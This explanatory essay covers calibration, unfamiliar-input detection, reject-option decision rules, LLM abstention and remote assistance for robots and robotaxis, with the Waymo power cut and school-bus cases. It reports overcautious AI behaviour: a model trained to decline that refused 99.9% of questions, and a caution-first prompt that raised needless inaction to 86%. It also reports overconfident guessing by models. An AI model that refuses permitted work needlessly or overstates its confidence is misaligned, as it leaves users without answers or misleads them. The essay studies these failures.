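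Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate in the latest version, 4%, so each is wrong on at most about 4 in 100 questions. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so each can be right on at most about two-thirds of the questions. The net score is based on the assumption that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Whether a user should prefer one of these models to Claude depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

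Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models rests on a different assumption, because it counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). A model that answers 79% of questions correctly therefore gains nearly four times as much from declining a question it would have got wrong as a model that answers 20% correctly.

AA-Omniscience does not collect confidence figures, so it cannot show whether answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Its instructions also don't define "confident". A model that is 60% sure raises its expected net score by answering, but 40% of such answers will be wrong and count as hallucinations.

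### Calibration after a shift

All these results apply to the questions in the test. A system's calibration is an average over a particular mix of cases, so it can change when the mix changes, even if the system stays the same.

In the earlier grey sheet example, 90% of the sheets are harmless on ordinary streets and 10% are harmless near building works. Suppose the robot can't tell the two kinds of street apart and always states an 80% chance that a sheet is harmless. If one sheet in eight in the test district is near building works, 80% are harmless overall and the robot is calibrated. If the company then sends it to a district where half the sheets are near building works, the robot will still state 80%, but only 50% of the sheets will be harmless.

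A developer can limit the possible damage only by making assumptions about the shift. Suppose the system was calibrated at confidence c in the test. Suppose also that each kind of case is as likely to go wrong as before, and that no kind becomes more than k times as common among the cases rated at c. Then

error rate after the shift ≤ k × (1 − c)

At 95% confidence with k = 3, the error rate is at most 15%. But no finite k covers a kind of case that never appeared in the test, so the system could state 95% confidence and be wrong on every such case.

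Some shifts have a simple correction. Suppose a program that examines eye scans is calibrated in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have a disease, and it gives one patient a 30% chance. In a screening programme where only 1% have the disease, the same scan should mean about 4%. The correction uses odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new group / odds in the old group)

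This works only if the developer has noticed the shift and knows how common the disease is in the new group. Diseased eyes must also look the same in both groups, and so must healthy eyes.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Many researchers have tried to make systems detect unfamiliar input themselves. Some unfamiliar inputs belong to a known category, such as a cartoon of a dog shown to a classifier trained on photographs, and the system may still classify them correctly. Others belong to a category the system doesn't have, so every available answer is wrong.

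Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe two common kinds of detector. One uses the classifier's output and raises an alarm if its highest probability is below a threshold, such as 60%. The other uses features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The developer finds the average features of each known category and measures how far a new input is from the nearest average:

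distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the input's features, μ is the category's average, and Σ is how much the features vary within the categories. Dividing by this variation gives a deviation more weight in features where the training examples are nearly identical. A feature 2 units from the average adds 4 to the squared distance if its standard deviation is 1, but 16 if it is 0.5.

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Low confidence shows only that the classifier can't distinguish between its categories, and a large distance shows only that the features are unusual. A bag draped over a bin may get 50% for each category and be flagged as unfamiliar, although the robot has seen plenty of both. An unfamiliar plastic sheet may get 97% for "bag" because it shares the features that distinguish bags from bins.

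The researchers demonstrated the problem by training a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then testing it on dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features it extracted from the two largely overlapped. The distance method's AUROC for telling dogs from the familiar categories was 0.537, barely better than chance.

They also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This time they fitted a separate classifier to the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which developers of a real detector could not do because they don't have the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two kinds of image on the harder sets. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. That slightly overstates the result, because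 their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might do better.

In the same networks, using only the most relevant features raised the distance method's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that helped detect one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose which features to use without knowing what the system will encounter. Li and colleagues also examined larger models, ensembles, an extra category for unfamiliar input, and training on examples of such input. They concluded that none of these solves the underlying problem.

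If the aim is to avoid errors, a low-confidence alarm is useful for finding ambiguous cases, even when the input is familiar. It doesn't help with the plastic sheet, where the classifier is confident but wrong. Li and colleagues accept that the detectors sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar objects and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one object in a thousand is unfamiliar, only about 2% of its alarms will be correct.

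### When detection can be learned

The difficulty applies to detectors in general. Suppose half of the objects a robot will meet are of unknown kinds, and a tenth of the familiar objects are bags that look like grey lumps. In one city, the unknown objects are all bright red, so the best detector accepts grey lumps as familiar and makes no errors. In another city, every unknown object also looks like a grey lump. The best detector there flags all grey lumps as unknown, which is wrong only for the bags, or 5% of all objects, whereas accepting them would be wrong for 50%.

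The training data contain only familiar objects, so they are the same for both cities. Whatever the robot learns to do with grey lumps will be worse than the best choice in one of the cities, and more training data won't help. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues proved more generally that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no method that learns only from familiar data is guaranteed to approach the best detector in every case.

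They also found conditions under which detection can be learned. In a simple case, the number of possible inputs is finite and familiar inputs never look like unfamiliar ones. For example, a parcel scanner can store every valid four-digit code it reads and flag all the others, and with enough data it will hardly ever be wrong. Street cameras produce far too many different pictures for this, so developers have to assume something about how unfamiliar objects will differ from familiar ones, and the detector's accuracy depends on how well that assumption holds.

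### A testing procedure

Developers should set aside test cases before training, and should set them aside in whole groups. If a company photographs each plastic sheet ten times and divides the pictures at random, the robot will be tested on sheets it has already seen. Holding out entire streets, months or hospitals gives a better idea of how the system will perform somewhere new. Developers need one held-out set for adjusting the confidence figures and another saved for the final test, because any adjustment will look better on the cases used to make it.

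Developers also need test cases from categories the system has never seen. They can train one version without examples of dogs and another without examples of bins, then check how confidently each misidentifies the missing category. People outside the team should choose some of these cases, as in DARPA's programme. For language models, developers should keep some questions private in case the public ones end up in training data. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its public and private questions, the average scores differed by only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that leaked questions raised the scores.

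To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, developers need 299 independent cases with no errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For an error rate below 0.5%, they need 598.

Developers should then split the results by kind of case, such as weather, district, language or difficulty. Suppose a chatbot always states 80% confidence. Nine-tenths of the test questions are in English, and it answers 82% of those correctly. The rest are in Yoruba, and it answers 62% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 0, but it is badly overconfident in Yoruba. For each group, the developers should report the number of cases, the average confidence, the accuracy and the error rate at the coverage they plan to use. They should choose the groups in advance, because with 40 groups and a 5% significance level, about two will look miscalibrated by chance.

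Once the system is in use, the company can monitor average confidence, the share of cases the system declines, the number of alarms for unfamiliar input, and the mix of places or languages, all without knowing the right answers. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but steady measurements are only weak evidence that the estimates can be trusted. A robot that mistakes every plastic sheet for a bag, with 97% confidence, will also produce steady measurements.

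The company has to check a random sample of the robot's decisions against the truth, including confident ones. If it checks only complaints and requests for help, it will miss confident errors that nobody reported. It should also send someone to inspect some of the objects the robot stopped for. If the robot's confidence turns out to be too high in one district, the company can lower its confidence figures there. But if the errors come from a new kind of object that the robot can't distinguish from harmless ones, lower figures will make it stop for the harmless ones too, and the company will need a better sensor or examples of the new object.

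## Setting the rule for acting or declining

When a robot's confidence figures are reliable, its designers still have to decide how confident it must be before it acts. If it is right 93% of the time about a certain kind of object, whether 93% is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake and of stopping.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right action costs nothing, a wrong one costs E, and declining to act costs D. If the system is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. That is less than D when

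p > 1 − D/E

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition programs that can reject an input. At the earlier costs of £100 for a collision and £5 for a stop, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%, so the robot should stop at 93% confidence. A company implicitly prices accidents when it chooses a threshold, even if it would rather not. The 99% threshold in the earlier example treats a collision as 100 times as bad as a stop.

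*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only for a system that knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. A robot that puts the probability at 96% when it is really 99% still acts correctly. If it is really 90%, the robot drives on when it should stop, at an average cost of £10 instead of £5.

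The cost of declining can also vary from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If stopping costs £5 on a wide pavement and £20 at the foot of a wheelchair ramp, the thresholds are 95% and 80%. A robot that uses 95% everywhere will block the ramp too often.

### When declining is dangerous

Doing nothing when in doubt is a good rule only where doing nothing is unlikely to cause much harm. Suppose a driverless car on a motorway detects a flat grey object ahead. If the object is solid, hitting it would do £1,000 of damage. If the car stops in a live lane, there is a 1% chance that another vehicle will run into it, at a cost of £50,000, so stopping costs £500 on average. The car should therefore drive on if it is more than 50% sure that the object is harmless. In heavier traffic the chance of a collision might be 2%, which lowers this threshold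 to zero, and the car should drive over the object however unsure it is. But if the object could be a person, wrongly driving on would be so much worse that the threshold would be close to 100%.

Engineers can change these numbers. For example, declining does less harm if a car can pull onto the hard shoulder, so the car can be more cautious.

Declining has a cost for chatbots too, because a user who gets no answer has to look elsewhere or go without. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a right answer 1 point, a wrong answer −L, and a refusal to answer an answerable question −C. The model should then answer when

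p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule with both costs measured against a right answer, so that E = 1 + L and D = 1 + C. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and refusing loses nothing, the threshold is 90%. If refusing loses 2 points instead, the threshold falls to 70%.

Telling a system to be careful may make it fail to act when it should. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a prompt that put caution first raised one model's rate of needless inaction from about 10% to 86%.

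### When to look again

A robot that is unsure can also gather more evidence before choosing, as when it lifted the sheet in the earlier example. The approach in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives a general formula for what a second look is worth:

value of looking = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of the best choice after looking

The robot should look again if this value is higher than the cost of the delay.

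Suppose the robot thinks an unrecognised object is 60% likely to be harmless. Its best choice is to stop, for £5. By moving its camera it can check whether the object lies flat, as 90% of harmless objects do but only 2% of harmful ones. The object will look flat 54.8% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.02). It is then 98.5% likely to be harmless, so the robot drives on. Otherwise it stops. The expected cost is

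0.008 × £100 + 0.452 × £5 = £3.06

so the look saves £1.94. If blocking the pavement costs 20p a second, a five-second look is worth taking and a ten-second look is not.

With a worse camera, 10% of harmful objects might also look flat. A flat appearance would then raise the robot's confidence that the object is harmless from 60% to 93%, which is still below the 95% threshold. The robot would stop no matter what the camera showed, so looking would have no value, like asking the operator about building works.

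Two such looks can still be worth taking. If their errors are independent and the object looks flat both times, it is 99.2% likely to be harmless, and the pair saves £2.05 before the cost of delay. A robot that assessed each look separately would never take the first. The second look adds no information if the same shadow misleads the camera both times.

A look is worth most when the robot's confidence is near the threshold. A look that always revealed the truth would save £4.75 at 95% confidence, £3 at 60%, and only about 48p at 99.5%.

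### When nobody trusts the probabilities

These calculations all need a probability, but for a new kind of object there may be no good estimate. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, distinguishes three situations. Under risk, the probabilities are known, as with a fair die. Under ambiguity, the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody can justify any particular probability.

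People treat risk and ambiguity differently. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether red or black wins, although no single estimate of the second urn's contents would justify both preferences.

Suppose the robots have driven over 20 sheets of a new kind and one was harmful. The best estimate of the chance of harm is 5%, but with so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The pavement is crowded, so stopping now costs £40. The robot could also drive over the sheet slowly, or squeeze past with one wheel on its edge. The regret of an action is its cost minus the cost of the action that would have turned out best.

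| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 25% | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive over | £0 | £100 | £5 | £25 | £100 | £60 |
| Drive over slowly | £5 | £75 | £8.50 | £22.50 | £75 | £35 |
| Squeeze past | £25 | £55 | £26.50 | £32.50 | £55 | £25 |
| Stop | £40 | £40 | £40 | £40 | £40 | £40 |

Each of the last four columns has its lowest figure in a different row, so four reasonable rules recommend four different actions.

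Under the expected-cost rule, the robot uses the best estimate, 5%, and drives over the sheet. The main objection is that the robot would do the same if the 5% came from 20,000 sheets instead of 20. Defenders can reply that driving at full speed has the lowest expected cost as long as the chance of harm is below one in six, so the exact figure hardly matters. They think a shortage of data is a reason to collect more, and that extra caution in every decision would only raise the average cost.

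Under the worst-case rule, known as maximin, the robot chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad, so it stops. It would also stop if only one sheet in a million were harmful, so it would rarely get anywhere. In an open environment, nobody can be sure they have identified the worst case either. For example, someone might trip over the stopped robot and be badly hurt. Defenders can answer that the rule is meant for irreparable harm, or for an opponent who picks the worst outcome on purpose, such as a hacker, whose next attack need not follow past frequencies.

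A robot that minimizes its highest regret squeezes past. Unlike the worst-case rule, this rule counts the cost of needless caution. Critics object that the robot's choice can depend on an option it would not take. If the city banned stopping there, the highest regrets of the other three actions would become £45, £20 and £25, and the robot would switch to driving over slowly. Defenders reply that regret is a comparison with the alternatives, so it should change when they do. Accident investigators make a similar comparison when they ask what else the robot could have done.

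Under an ambiguity-averse rule, the robot assumes the least favourable probability in a plausible range. Here that is 25%, so it drives over slowly. Bogdan mentions this rule, from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, and a milder one from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji that gives extra weight to unfavourable probabilities without ignoring the others. One objection is that someone has to choose the range, and that choice can turn the rule into the worst-case rule (0% to 100%) or the expected-cost rule (a single figure). Data can narrow the choice. If 25 of 500 sheets were harmful, the interval would run from about 3% to 7%, and the robot would drive over at full speed.

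For a fleet that makes thousands of small decisions with well-tested probabilities, expected cost is the best default because it gives the lowest average cost. The ambiguity-averse rule makes sense for new kinds of object until the company has more data. None of the four rules covers an action or outcome that the engineers left out of the table.

Longer reasoning does not make up for a lack of evidence. Bogdan gave seven language models questions on which they had little reliable evidence, such as one-off forecasts and moral dilemmas, and varied how long they reasoned. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26) on these questions, but not on similar questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, weaker in the two leading ones, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Questions without settled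 answers are hard to mark, so the size of the drop may depend on the marking scheme.

### Grading by the same arithmetic

Chow's rule also applies to the tests described earlier, which give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer and so encourage language models to guess. On these tests D equals E, so the threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

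They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. Under right-or-wrong grading it would expect 0.8 or 0.7 points and should answer both times.

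The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two OpenAI models 4,326 factual questions without stating a penalty. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. If only correct answers count, o4-mini ranks first. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini ranks first, scoring about −46 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's −210.

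### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer has had limited success. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models declined more often as the target rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Having the model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed helped. When the questions did not state the scoring, this check lowered accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

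*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models responded less to stated penalties. They kept answering nearly every question, even as the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, applying Chow's rule to each model's stated confidence improved the scores of all ten models tested. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, where declining every question would score 0. None of the ten scored above 0, because the models also overstated their confidence.

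Models may still use their confidence without following a stated threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given no threshold, declined more often when its confidence was lower. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

A model that declines often is not necessarily following the rule either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With a target of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the share of questions they declined by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, the target barely affected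 their choice.

Moon then applied the threshold outside the model, using a program that estimated the probability that each answer was right and showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the target. At a target of 50%, the program showed 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. Models told to reply "I abstain" were right in 82% of their answers but answered only 7% of questions, so the program scored better overall. At a target of 75%, the two methods did not clearly differ. When Moon calibrated the program on one set of questions and used it on another, less familiar set, it scored worse at 75% than declining every question would have. An external threshold makes a system answer less as the target rises, but it depends on the same probability estimates and has the same weakness under distribution shift.

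### Training models to decline

Developers have also built penalties for wrong answers into reinforcement learning. A common scheme gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence, whatever the application needs. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

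But training can also teach a model to decline almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a model that searches Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. The model declined 99.9% of questions, although by Chow's rule it should have declined only when its chance of being right was below 5%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically how this kind of collapse can happen. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, which sets the threshold at 82%, and the model's chance of being right is usually lower than that. Answering then loses points on average, so training makes the model answer less. The model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so it also answers less where it would have been right. Once it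 hardly ever answers, training has almost no right answers left to reward. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model also weakens. Meanwhile, the average score climbs towards zero, so developers who watch only the score will think training is going well.

In one of Che and colleagues' tests, it took a small model only ten training steps or fewer to stop answering questions it could still solve. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training. To avoid this, Che and colleagues train the model to always answer and state its confidence, rewarding it for accuracy and honest confidence. They apply the threshold only when the system is in use.

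Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by first training their model on examples of successful searches. They also tried a reward for declining that was higher for questions the model had usually got wrong. Per 100 questions, the results were:

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 11.6 |
| Varies by question | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 25.0 |
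| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6 | 13.3 | 44.1 | 29.3 |

The varying reward prevented about 16 wrong answers but also lost about two right ones. Zhang and colleagues prefer it because it does best on their own measure, which combines the share of questions answered correctly with the share of answers that are right. But it is better than the fixed reward only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right one does good, so the fixed reward is better if the harm and the good are equal.

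Training a separate program to judge a model's answers may be easier than training the model to decline. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, with thresholds of 65% and 85%. Their changes to reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains. On one set of trivia questions, a trained answer checker did better than the model's own calibrated confidence. It showed 31% of answers, compared with 20%, and 14.5% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23%. On a second set, not used for training or calibration, the checker again did better than the model's own confidence but scored slightly lower than declining every question would have.

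### The cost of declining too often

A model can lower its error rate by refusing more, so a test also has to count needless refusals. Half of the 15,000 questions in *UtilityBench* have a definite answer, and the other half call for a refusal or a request for clarification, for instance because information is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower. When Lei and colleagues turned on reasoning in four models, all four answered more of the answerable questions correctly but declined fewer of those they should have declined. The overall scores depend on other language models' estimates of how much harm each error would do, and on the 2-point penalty the researchers chose for a needless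 refusal.

Declining may also hurt some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models tend to do worse on minority cultures and on languages with little training data. A model trained to decline where it often fails would more often leave people who ask about those subjects without an answer. An average cost, such as the £5 for each of the robot's stops, would hide that difference.

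## Asking a person and stopping safely

A robot that isn't confident enough to act can ask a person, but asking takes time and people sometimes answer wrongly. If nobody answers, the robot needs a safe way to stop.

### The cost of a question

Suppose workers have dug up part of a pavement, and a delivery robot has to pass on the left or the right. One side is firm and the other will give way. The robot is 90% confident in the left side. A wrong choice costs £100, and giving up and taking another street costs £5. The robot can also ask an operator which side to take:

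cost of asking = cost of the delay + operator's error rate × cost of an error

If the delay costs £1 and the operator is wrong 2% of the time, asking costs £1 + 0.02 × £100 = £3. Driving on costs £10 on average, so the robot should ask. Under Chow's rule, a robot that can only act or decline should act when its confidence is above 95%. This robot can also ask, so it should ask whenever its confidence is below 97% and never give up without asking.

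If the operator is busy and the delay costs £6, asking costs £8, because the operator's errors add £2. The robot should then take another street, which costs £5. The two options cost the same when the delay costs £3. If blocking the pavement costs 20p a second, as before, the robot should ask only if it expects an answer within 15 seconds.

A fixed rule, such as "ask a person when less than 97% sure", doesn't account for how long the robot will wait for an answer or how much its question will delay other robots. If the question keeps ten of them waiting five seconds longer, the company loses another £10, which the robot's calculation leaves out.

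### Doubts that arrive together

Suppose the company has 100 robots and two operators, who each take five seconds to answer a question. Each robot has a 2% chance of needing help in any minute, so the operators receive two questions a minute on average and can answer 24. If each robot needs help independently of the others, the chance that more than ten ask in the same minute is about 1 in 180,000.

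Then the street lights fail, and all 100 robots ask an operator for help at once. Only six get an answer within 15 seconds, and the last two wait more than four minutes. The company has enough operators when robots become uncertain independently, but not when a single cause affects them all at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can send questions to remote assistants, who reply with information or advice but do not steer the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

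The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

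Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose far above their usual level, and some cars stood at intersections until an assistant replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total doesn't show how many were due to dark signals.

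A stopped car can do harm even if it eventually drives on. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars on the afternoon and evening of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

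Waymo apologized at a later city hearing and said that the surge in requests had delayed both its answers to the cars and the hotline people were using to get cars moved, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

Before Waymo explained the backlog, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their phone connection. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed the queue badly, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone. Waymo's account confirms that there was a queue but doesn't show how well the company managed it.

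Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". By the earlier tests, it was a functional insufficiency of the whole service. The cars waited for confirmation as designed, but Waymo had chosen that design early on, when its fleet was smaller. Waymo called the situation novel, but Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that California loses power all the time.

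### What Waymo changed

Most of the cars' requests had the same cause, a power cut that had left hundreds of signals dark. One person who knew about it could have told the whole fleet. Waymo's main change takes roughly this approach. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can respond sooner.

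These changes should help in the next power cut, but they may not help with smoke or an earthquake. Any mistake in a message to the whole fleet also reaches every car. A more general safeguard is to limit the number of cars on the road to what the assistants can support.

At least one company does this. Zoox, which runs robotaxis, told US senator Edward Markey that it monitors how busy its remote assistants are and can make fewer robotaxis available or bring in more staff. Markey had asked seven companies about their remote assistance in February 2026, and his office published the replies together, including the one from Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo replied that its cars request context even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of these requests before anyone answers. Such requests do little harm when assistants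 are free and the car doesn't need to wait, but during a surge they take up places in the queue that other cars need.

Outsiders can't tell how close a company is to its limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that none of the seven companies would disclose how often assistants intervene. California rules approved on 28 April 2026 require companies to respond to hotline calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to Zhou (2026) in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. San Francisco had asked for more, including emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet.

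### When the helper is wrong

A prompt answer can still be wrong. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out, though it did not crash.

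Suppose, for illustration, that the car had put the chance that the signals were on at 95%, and that assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. The assistant could have said "No" because the signals were on and the assistant was wrong (0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019), or because the signals were off and the assistant was right (0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049). Then

P(signals on | "No") = 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049) ≈ 28%

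This chance is far too high for the car to proceed. If an error is 20 times as bad as staying put, as in the robot example, the car should drive on only when the chance is below 5%. With children crossing the road, the limit should be much lower. Even with a 5% limit, a single "No" would be enough only if the car was initially less than about 72% sure that the signals were on.

A second, independent "No" would reduce the chance that the signals were on from 28% to about 0.8%. But another assistant looking at the same unclear picture might make the same mistake. The 2% error rate may also be too low, because cars tend to ask about the cases that are hardest to judge. If assistants were wrong 10% of the time on such questions, the chance would still be 68% after one "No".

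The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not give the car's confidence. If the car was only 50% sure, a "No" would reduce that to 2%, and driving on would look less unreasonable. But then investigators would have to ask why a car in clear daylight was so unsure about flashing lights and two extended arms. The wording of the question may also have contributed. It covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have referred to either. It would be better to ask about one thing at a time and let the assistant reply "I can't tell".

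All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cites the Austin event as a reason to doubt this. A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles. If it asked a question because its perception was unclear, it can't check the answer that way, but it can combine the answer with its original estimate, as in the calculation above.

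The delivery robot would benefit from doing this too. If it is 90% confident in the left side and the operator says "right", there is still about a 16% chance that the left side is the firm one. The robot should take another street, since following the operator would cost about £16 on average. Taking another street whenever the operator disagrees reduces the total cost of asking from £3 to £1.78.

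Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. That seems unlikely unless the connection was much slower than usual. Waymo says the median one-way delay to its US centres is about 150 milliseconds, and the bus's arms were still out when the car passed.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the important question is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. This matters for the school bus recall, which changed how the cars behave. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 illegal passes during the 2025 school year. If assistants' wrong answers contributed to other illegal passes besides the one in January, better driving software will not be enough, because a car that always waits for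 active signals will still drive on if it accepts an assistant's wrong answer that they are off.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a household robot should ask the user for help. Suppose a user tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps, along with an option for "none of these", and assigns each a probability. Conformal prediction then narrows the list. The robot acts if only one step remains and asks the user to choose if there are several.

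Designers choose a target success rate, and the robot asks for help as often as needed to meet it. The guarantee depends on users answering correctly, as well as on the usual conditions for conformal prediction. If a robot asks for help with 30% of its tasks and users are wrong 2% of the time, its success rate could fall by 0.6 percentage points.

The number of options in the set is a poor guide to whether the robot should ask a question. The earlier classifier's sets include every category with a probability of at least 25%. If the classifier rates an object 50% "bin" and 50% "bicycle", the robot asks, although it would steer round either one. If the classifier rates an object 78% "bag" and 22% "dog", the set contains only "bag", and the robot drives on without asking. A rule based on the consequences of each action would avoid both mistakes, but unlike conformal prediction, it needs probabilities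 that the designers can trust.

Later researchers tried to reduce needless questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gave the language model examples of careful reasoning about similar instructions. Combined with conformal prediction, this kept the guarantee while the robot asked fewer needless questions. In *Explore until Confident* (Ren and colleagues, 2024), robots that were asked about indoor scenes looked around until they were confident enough to answer, instead of asking a person.

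### Choosing a fallback

If the person doesn't answer in time, or the answer doesn't resolve the uncertainty, the system needs a fallback. A vehicle has four main options, each with different requirements and risks.

| Fallback | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
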